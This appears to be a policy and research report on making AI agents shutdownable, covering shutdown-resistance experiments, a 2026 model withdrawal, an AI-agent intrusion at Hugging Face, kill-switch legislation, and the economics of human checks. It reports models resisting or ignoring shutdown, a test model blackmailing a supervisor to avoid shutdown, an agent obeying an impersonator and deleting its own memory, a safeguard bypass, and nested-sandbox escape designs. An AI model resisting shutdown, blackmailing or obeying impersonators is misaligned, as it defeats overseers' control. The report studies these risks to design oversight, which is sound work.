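In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with agents that collect coins on a grid and can reach a button that makes the game longer. The training penalised an agent for repeatedly choosing the same game length. According to Thorstad, the trained agents varied the length almost evenly and collected nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. The team also applied the method to language models, which then gave fewer answers that would influence their own shutdown.

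When a longer game offers more coins, an ordinary agent learns to extend it, but one of Thornley's agents would do so only about half the time, however many coins it could gain. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a "safety tax". It would be a serious drawback in an agent that decides how long to work. If the user or the harness sets the length of the work, the agent loses little by having no preference about it.

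### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer, a computer scientist, suggests making shutdown the AI's primary goal and helping people its secondary goal. The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes. Designers would make the outer one as strong as possible and the inner one weak enough that any capability that worried them would let the AI escape it and reach an off switch just outside. For instance, the switch could be a public web page that shuts the AI down when the AI visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted web access would then use it to switch itself off. A weaker AI could not escape, so its best option would be to do its work.

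Earlier authors, including Martin and colleagues in 2016 and Goldstein and Robinson in 2025, had explored AI that tries to bring about its own shutdown. By design, this breaks Thornley's second requirement.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers following this plan would never create a dangerous AI, but it needs four strong assumptions:

- The designers foresee every dangerous capability.
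- They test AIs in small enough steps that a weaker one gets out of the inner sandbox before anyone builds a dangerous one.
- The AI switches itself off as soon as it can.
- People then stop building stronger AIs.

He acknowledges three problems. The AI might do damage on its way to the switch, people might come to depend on it before it finds the way out, and developers might strengthen the inner sandbox after every shutdown to get the AI back to work. The last seems quite likely, given how readily people loosen permission rules that interrupt them. Language models pose a further difficulty, because the prompt that states the goal is only one influence on what the model does. A model trained to complete every objective might finish its second goal before turning to the first.

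### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The theory describes idealised agents, so experiments are needed to show whether language models resist shutdown. In the best-known study, which Thorstad describes, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, each model was told that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer more problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

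Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task, it still resisted in 67% of runs. Its resistance fell to 2% only when they told it that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

The obvious objection is that the models had conflicting instructions. They had been told to solve the problems, but not why the shutdown should come first. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two researchers at Google DeepMind, investigated this objection. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions also explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the models learned that the shutdown would wipe them out and that a more capable system would replace them.

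A model with a strong drive to preserve itself should have resisted more in that last case, so the result is evidence against such a drive. The result is consistent with Russell's argument that an unfinished task is reason enough to stay on.

Thorstad adds that this was one study of one task in which nothing harmful could happen, and that the problem lay mostly with Grok 4. He suggests that the results for the other twelve models may be evidence against widespread resistance. This understates the resistance of o3 and GPT-5, which resisted in roughly nine runs out of ten until someone told them to comply. A person trying to stop a runaway agent may not have time to find the right wording.

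Other tests are more contrived. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional e-mails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The experiment shows that blackmail was possible, but the researchers had supplied both the motive and the means, so it doesn't measure how often this would happen in an office.

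### Models of 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the fullest test of newer models, uses recordings of agents at work rather than invented scenarios. The researchers cut each recording off at some point, inserted a request to stop and noted how a model responded. The recordings came from 50 tasks in each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten stopping points in each recording, there were 63,000 tests.

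A model cannot tell from the text alone whether a stop request comes from its operator or from an attacker. Biyani and colleagues therefore added a digital signature to the requests, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, and gave the models a way to have it checked. The models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

In an earlier round, the requests arrived as plain text that the agents could not verify, and most models ignored more of them. The researchers also planted fake stop requests in files and query results that the agents read during their tasks. The correct response to these was to continue the task. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

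| Model | Genuine requests not obeyed, with signature check | Genuine requests not obeyed, without check | Fake requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

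Without a signature check, models that readily obeyed genuine requests also tended to obey fake ones. Claude Fable 5 resisted nearly all the fake requests but ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones. With the check, it obeyed every genuine request. Much of the apparent resistance in the third column may therefore be reasonable suspicion that a request is fake.

Suspicion does not explain all the failures. On SWE-chat, about 61% of them came after the model had received confirmation that the signature was valid. These cases make up a little under 1% of all SWE-chat requests, but they are the clearest examples of a model continuing despite a known instruction. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. After a warning that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

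Such explanations deserve the same caution as the "confession" at PocketOS. In about half of the failures on SWE-bench, the model gave no reason. In most failures on the two benchmarks, the model just issued its next command, so an operator who looked only for open refusals would have missed them.

The wording of the instruction mattered here too. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to obey 18.2% of plain requests to stop now, while all seven models together failed to obey only 0.3% of messages saying that the task had been cancelled.

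#### Did the models suspect a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or just differently. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Transcripts from the two programming benchmarks scored about 0.95 and 0.98 once they included the stop request. Those from SWE-chat scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 given to transcripts of real use. This makes the SWE-chat results harder to dismiss as artefacts of testing, though the tested models may have judged their situation differently from the two models that rated the transcripts.

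A more basic limit is that the tests measure only whether a model agrees to stop once the request has arrived. The models had no chance to tamper with the stop mechanism, which models could do in the study by Schlatter and colleagues, or to persuade anyone not to use it. An agent that talked its operator out of ever sending a stop request would get a perfect score. The low rates are encouraging evidence of obedience in programming work, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent would try to prevent a shutdown.

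### What the 16% measures

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 21 models in a benchmark of ordinary workplace scenarios, with no harmful request or attacker. Each scenario centered on a motive that might tempt an agent to misbehave. When the motive was resisting shutdown or restrictions, the agents took a harmful action 15.8% of the time.

The harmful action could be a deception or a breach of privacy and did not have to prevent a shutdown. Another model judged whether it had occurred. So the 15.8% is not a more realistic estimate of what the 88% to 95% measured, and it is more useful to compare it with the results for the benchmark's other motives. In these scenarios, a threat of shutdown led to harm less often than the temptation to take shortcuts, which did so in 26.0% of cases. The average over all the scenarios was 20.9%.

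Blackmail was the rarest kind of harm that Chen and colleagues measured in the benchmark, at 0.3%. They also told one model, GPT-4.1, either that its situation was real or that it was a simulation. It did harm in 21.25% of scenarios when told they were real and 18.75% when told they were simulated. The difference is ten scenarios in 400, which could easily be chance, so it only weakly supports the worry that models behave better when they know they are in a test.

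### The agent that obeyed a stranger

An agent that stops when anyone tells it to is also unsafe. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had their own e-mail accounts, files and access to the chat service Discord. One agent, Ash, had an owner called Chris. A researcher impersonated the owner by changing their display name to "Chris" and gave Ash orders.

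A researcher used the name of Ash's owner to try to pass as the owner. This failed in the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, because Ash checked the permanent user ID behind the name. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, and asked it to shut down. This time Ash accepted the researcher as its owner. According to the study's summary, Ash complied with the shutdown, although the caption to the published screenshot describes it only as beginning to prepare one. Ash also deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the researcher administrative access.

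In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a shared document of rules that the researcher could edit. After the researcher added a "security test day" to the rules, Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to try to make it shut down. These single demonstrations by people looking for weaknesses show that an agent may treat a display name or a shared document as authority, but not how often this happens.

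Ash also failed to stop when it said it would. Under pressure from a researcher who accused it of a breach of privacy, it declared more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but then answered the next person who wrote to it. Its software had no mechanism to halt it when it made such a declaration.

### Where the stop belongs

The simplest remedy is for the harness to stop the agent regardless of the model's response. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, a controller checked the signature but left the decision to the model. A harness could instead end the loop and refuse further tool calls as soon as the signature proved valid. It would still have to deal with actions already under way, which the agent frameworks in Khan's tests often failed to do.

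The harness should also authenticate stop requests. Many of the models that ignored a stop request on Terminal-Bench called it suspicious, but few of those had used the available check. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, which would have helped against the person impersonating Chris. But Ash could edit its own instruction files, so a stranger who won its trust in another way could have asked it to replace the ID. A key that the harness checks, and that the agent can neither read nor change, avoids this problem. It also prevents fake requests in files from triggering the stop mechanism, because the harness would not act on unsigned text. The model might still stop work after reading a fake request, so the harness should alert the operator when an agent stops without a signed one.

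Putting the shutdown mechanism outside the model works only if the agent cannot reach it. The models in the study by Schlatter and colleagues could reach theirs. The mechanism is out of reach of a company's agent when none of the agent's credentials give access to the machine or account that runs it. Those include credentials the agent was never meant to have, such as the token PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file.

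The model's behaviour still matters. An agent stopped halfway through moving a database may need to cooperate to reach a safe state, unless the developer has planned one that the harness can reach alone. An agent could also persuade the operator not to use an external switch, so the theorists' concern with the agent's motives remains relevant even where the engineering is sound.

Strict authentication also has a drawback, because it shuts out people who can see the harm but do not have the key. Perez notes that when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defences before it knew whose agents they were.

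## Who may order a shutdown: two events of 2026 and the laws on stopping

A stop mechanism is little use if nobody has the authority to use it, or if those who have it don't know that anything is wrong. Both problems came up in the summer of 2026, and no law on AI provided for either of the stops that followed. In June the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew them from everyone. In July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had to stop OpenAI test agents that had broken into its systems.

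### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality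 in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor lapse, because weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tested could write the same code. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side by quoting David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or pull the model. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot easily judge which account is right.

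On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Bove (2026) calls the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

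Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the government's legal authority is plausible but uncertain. The Commerce Department probably relied on its export regulations, which allow it to require a company to get a licence by sending it a letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

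People who use a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. A control on the weights alone would have left ordinary users unaffected and mainly restricted Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers the company needed to fix the safeguards.

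### The break-in at Hugging Face

The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Intrusion at Hugging Face*. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about four and a half days of activity and 17,600 recovered actions. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Its staff then shut the agents out, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials.

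In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had stopped it. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. An outside investigation later found that about 700 agents had taken part.

OpenAI was in the best position to stop these agents, because it was running them. But it did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Hugging Face could keep the agents out of its own systems but had no way to halt them. If they had moved on to another company, that company would have had to detect them itself.

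Model providers' filters also blocked requests from Hugging Face's staff when they tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights that they could run on their own machines.

State authorities became involved after the intrusion. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and Alabama opened an investigation. California then opened its own, Shopifreaks reported (*California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.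 Such a suit may make companies more careful, but it came four months after the intrusion ended.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that a "kill switch" is only one part of what the law has to provide. For any arrangement to stop a dangerous system, he asks what people can technically stop, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts.

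All four questions have simple answers for an escalator. The danger is visible, the button is marked and anyone may press it. But giving everyone the authority to stop a machine does not ensure that anyone will use that authority. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later.

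The two events of 2026 had very different answers.

| Question | June: Anthropic's models | July: the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| What could people stop? | Access for everyone, but not for foreign nationals alone | Hugging Face could block the agents' access; OpenAI could halt the agents |
| Who acted? | The Commerce Department gave the order and Anthropic carried it out | Hugging Face |
| On what evidence? | A reported way around the safeguards, whose importance Anthropic disputed | Alerts from Hugging Face's own monitoring |
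| Whose knowledge counted? | That of Amazon's researchers and the government | That of Hugging Face's security team |
| How long did it take? | Hours to stop; up to 19 days to restore | About four and a half days from start to finish |

In June the government knew which company to order, and the dispute was over whether it had good reason to. In July there was an obvious reason to act, but OpenAI had not noticed it, and nobody outside OpenAI could have known which company to order.

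### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) in the US House of Representatives. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, order companies to slow or stop their AI systems.

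#### What companies would have to do

The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, at US cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through an online service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill exempts personal, academic and other non-commercial uses. The Secretary would update these definitions every year.

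Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring companies to be able to:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the whole system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures that match the severity of the risk, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. A backup or earlier version would help where a sudden stop is dangerous, for example if a hospital relies on the system. The Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the section on emergency orders requires only that an order be proportionate to the incident.

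#### When the Secretary could give an order

The Secretary could give an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
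- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

One supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the power as covering systems that pose "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The text is narrower in that a risk alone does not permit an order, but broader in that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. For example, an agent that disables its off switch would qualify before it had hurt anyone. Read literally, the fourth kind could include an agent that deletes the wrong files while pursuing a goal nobody gave it. The proportionality requirement would then have to prevent a drastic response to a small mistake.

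A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would check this through an audit or inspection and report to Congress. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The text sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for switching the system back on.

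Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The maximum penalty would be $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $20 million is about two weeks' revenue. For one with $50 billion, it is about 15% of one day's revenue, so paying the fine could cost less than going offline. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

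At the end of November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, which should help him press for the bill in the new Congress if it fails in this one.

#### Applying the bill to July and June

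The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both incidents. The bill's text gives little support for this claim. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the intrusion public, so the drafters probably did not have that case in mind.

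The biggest obstacle in the July case is the bill's exemption for testing. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately looking for a system's weaknesses. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the break-in happened "during an internal evaluation". The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's live systems were not one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exemption still applied.

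The agents used an unreleased research model alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. The bill covers a company because of the systems it offers to others, so a model it uses only internally seems to fall outside the bill. Once one product brings a company under the bill, the government might argue that the company's duties extend to its other large models, but the text does not settle this.

Even with clearer definitions, the Secretary would not have known during the intrusion which company to order to shut down its agents, because Hugging Face had ended it before OpenAI identified the agents as its own. After identifying them, OpenAI would have had another 15 days to file its report. The bill requires companies to be able to stop a system, but not to monitor it closely enough to know when they should.

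The June order does not fit much better. Getting around a model's safeguards does not necessarily make it pursue a goal of its own, hide anything or resist shutdown. Amazon's researchers may also have been doing the kind of testing that the bill exempts. The Secretary would therefore probably have lacked the power to order the withdrawal, but the bill would not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls again.

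### The European Union's stop button

The EU's AI Act has two provisions on stopping "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes systems used to screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it and bring it to a safe state. Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor it and suspend its use if there is reason to think that it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed.

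These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Many of the agents in this report would probably not count as high-risk. A coding agent like the one at PocketOS can destroy a company's database, but software development is not one of the listed uses.

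Suppose an employer uses an agent to screen job applicants and notices that it rejects nearly everyone over fifty. The employer must suspend its own use and inform the provider and the national authority. The provider's other customers can keep using the agent until they notice the same problem or until the provider or the authority acts. The authority can require the provider to withdraw or recall a system, which can include disabling it, but it cannot order anyone to press the stop button that Article 14 requires.

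Perez identifies several other gaps. The Act does not define a safe state. The deployer must judge the risk largely from the provider's instructions. If another company puts its name on a high-risk system or modifies it substantially, that company takes over the provider's duties. The original developer may still run the model but owes the new provider only information and technical help, so the duty to make the system stoppable can pass to a company that is less able to stop it.

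Article 93 separately allows the European Commission to require providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on a provider that refuses. This power to restrict or withdraw models is the EU's closest equivalent to the June order. It removes a model from the market and is not designed to interrupt a single agent mid-task.

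### Korea, Vietnam and the gaps in other rules

Since 2020, Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has let the head of any central government agency require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the minister responsible can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency might order a shutdown from a company that has not built one. The law also does not name a lead agency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds a power to order companies to end violations, but only after an investigation.

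Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides the responsibility more clearly. Developers and providers must act after a serious incident, and state agencies can require them to suspend or recall the system.

Perez examined forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those, in the EU, Korea and Vietnam, are aimed at a system in operation. The others mostly suspend a service or end a customer's right to use it. The US states of California and New York require developers to report certain serious incidents, but neither state's law gives the office that receives the reports the power to stop the model.

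The figure of seven in forty somewhat understates how much the law covers. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, which deal mainly with disclosure and users in distress. Counting those thirteen as one would make the figure seven in 28. Perez also leaves out laws on particular activities, such as the permit rules that took Cruise's driverless cars off the road in California. His more specific findings are harder to discount. None of the forty specifies the order in which the parts of an agent should stop, and none fully specifies what records to keep or who may restart the system.

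Perez counts six places where people can intervene to stop an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them and the power supply. If the provider stops the model, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the customer shuts down the program, someone can restart it elsewhere. None of the laws in force that Perez examined covers the servers, the processors or the power supply.

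### What stopped harmful systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents according to fixed instructions. He set aside 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm and settled disagreements between the models by rules written in advance.

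In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nobody stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing it after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by private organisations such as the developer, 58 were orders from government agencies, 41 came from courts and 34 from platforms or cloud providers. Automatic cut-offs built into the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, accounted for only 32.

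Perez then asked what had been missing in the 972 cases where nobody stopped the system. In 340, someone could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal authority or the necessary technology did not exist.

| Harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
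| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| All | 506 | 126 |

The pattern also reversed for systems that act with little supervision. Of the 632 cases, 35 involved such systems, and technology was missing in 30 of these and authority in only 5. This suggests that a law on agents should require companies to build ways of stopping them, because the power to order a shutdown achieves little if the company cannot carry it out.

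Only 6 of the 30 systems behind that conclusion were software agents, the kind this report is about. Another 15 were vehicles and 8 were robots. The data also end in May 2026, before either of the summer's events. The July break-in would fit neither column of the table, since OpenAI presumably had both the authority and the means to halt its own agents, but it did not know they were attacking someone.

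Like other collections of incidents, the database tends to miss harm that someone quietly prevented, so the 80% is not the rate at which attempts to stop AI systems fail. The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. When Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, he changed the result in 5.

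The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less certain. Perez did not measure how often the models agreed on it, and his rules counted deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. A reader who thinks the main difficulty is detecting such content would count many of those cases as missing technology. This choice affects the physical harms less, though 18 of the 51 physical harms where the necessary technology was missing involved chatbots, for example when a user harmed themselves after a conversation.

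Experiments have produced shutdown resistance in some models, but it appears only twice in the 1,213 incidents. In 2022 a Cruise car pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither seems to be a clear case of a system protecting itself from being switched off.

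### Should governments be able to order a shutdown?

Supporters of H.R. 9917 argue that society should not have to rely on companies' goodwill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI notes that no law guarantees that the developers of the most powerful models can shut them down. The sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to be able to do so. Anthropic objected to the June order, but it also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Much of the dispute is therefore about the terms on which a government should have this power.

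Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when a shutdown is justified. H.R. 9917 gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, which is clearer than Korea's law but puts the power in the hands of a political appointee. Rozenshtein's account of the June order shows why this may worry companies. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and the Secretary of Defense, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order. None of this proves the motive was political, but a company in that position would have reason to want a quick and independent review.

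Court review under the bill may be too slow for that, because the order stays in force during review and the court has no deadline. Perez proposes that an emergency order should give reasons, state what the company must do to resume, and lapse after a short period unless the government shows again that it is necessary. This seems a sensible addition, because the government could still act fast, and a mistaken order would end if nobody could justify renewing it.

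What to shut off is partly a technical question. The June order was aimed at foreign nationals but cut off American users too, because Anthropic had no way to separate them. The bill would require companies to be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use, which would make narrower orders possible. But a shutdown has no effect on copies of a model that others have downloaded, and the bill depends on companies to carry out the orders, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes. Perez would extend emergency orders to cloud providers and the services that connect agents to their tools. That could help if a developer would not or could not act, though it might interrupt unrelated customers on the same machines.

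Evidence may be the hardest of the three. The bill requires the Secretary to determine that an incident has occurred but sets no standard of evidence. Aviation regulators have acted on preliminary evidence, as when the US grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two fatal crashes. But they could draw on airlines' own engineers and flight data and on independent accident investigators. Companies that use an AI model generally cannot inspect it, and regulators are only beginning to learn how to test one, so the government would often have to rely on the developer's account. The Secretary could demand documents and testimony, which would help in an investigation lasting weeks but probably not during an attack that is over in days.

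Some critics think the switch itself is dangerous, a charge the Washington Examiner makes in the title of *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). The switch does create at least one real security problem, because anyone who can impersonate the government could use a shutdown order to disable systems that hospitals or power companies depend on. Perez therefore wants companies to verify both who sent an order and whether that person has the authority to give it. They would need to agree on a verification method with the government beforehand, since a real order and a forged one could both arrive as an unexpected letter late on a Friday afternoon.

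## When a check is worth its cost, and how far limits should go

A company that uses an AI agent has to decide whether someone should look at a payment or a deletion before the agent goes ahead. Such decisions are far more common than orders to shut down a whole AI model, which few people will ever have to give. A check takes time and sometimes blocks a legitimate action, so it has to prevent enough harm to justify the delays and mistakes. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that oversight can undermine an agent's main benefit, which is that it works on its own. The same trade-off underlies a wider dispute about how much autonomy people should give agents.

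### The value of one check

A check is worth making if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *c* the chance that the check catches the mistake, *L* the loss this avoids and *k* the cost of the check. Suppose an agent wants to delete a database. There is a 0.1% chance that it has picked the wrong one, a reviewer would notice half of such mistakes, and losing the wrong database would cost $500,000. The check is then worth

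0.001 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $250

These figures and those in the examples that follow are invented. If the reviewer's time costs $5, the check is worth making, and would be even if only one such deletion in 50,000 were wrong. If a mistake cost $50, the same check would be worth making only if more than one action in five were wrong.

The cost of a check should include the cost of legitimate actions that the reviewer blocks by mistake. If the reviewer blocks 2% of legitimate actions and each mistake costs $100 to sort out, this adds about $2 to the average cost of a check.

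A check is worth less when the action can be undone, because a mistake then does less damage. If the company can restore the database from a backup for $2,000, the check is worth only $1, which is less than the reviewer's time costs. The company would do better to let the agent go ahead and pay for an occasional restoration.

This assumes that the backup works. If one restoration in 100 fails, the average loss from a wrong deletion is

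0.99 × $2,000 + 0.01 × $500,000 = $6,980

and the check is worth about $3.50. If one in ten fails, it is worth about $26, and the company should make the check after all. Most of that value comes from the chance that the restoration fails, which a company can reduce by practising one before it needs it.

### Fewer checks, better checks

The formula uses a fixed catch rate, but approval fatigue lowers that rate as the number of checks grows. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them irreversible, and each action has a 1% chance of being wrong. Without checks, the company can expect 0.1 irreversible losses.

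| What a person checks | Mistakes caught | Irreversible losses prevented, on average | Time at 30 seconds a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ten irreversible actions | 80% | 0.08 | 5 minutes |
| All 1,000 actions | 10% | 0.01 | 8 hours 20 minutes |

Checking everything would also catch about one reversible mistake, but the company could have undone that one anyway.

The 10% catch rate is close to that of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, but the 80% is harder to defend, because even early in a session they refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. At a 17% catch rate, checking the ten irreversible actions would prevent 0.017 losses. That is still more than checking everything would prevent, for a hundredth of the effort, but reviewers would miss most of the dangerous actions. They therefore need both fewer requests and enough information to judge the ones that remain.

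### Where the calculation breaks down

Companies rarely know the chance that an action is wrong, but sometimes this doesn't matter. If the true chance in the database example were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the check would be worth $25, which is still more than it costs. The uncertainty matters more for medium-sized losses, where a tenfold error can change whether a check is worth its cost. It also matters when someone is attacking the agent, because past mistakes are a poor guide to what an attacker will make it do.

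A company may also be wrong about which actions are irreversible. If its labels miss one of the ten in the example, checking the other nine prevents 0.072 losses instead of 0.08. The difference is small, but the missed action may be the most dangerous of the ten, because nobody prepares a backup for an action they believe they can undo.

One mistake can also cause others. An agent that has saved a wrong account number may use it every month, so catching the first payment can prevent a series of losses.

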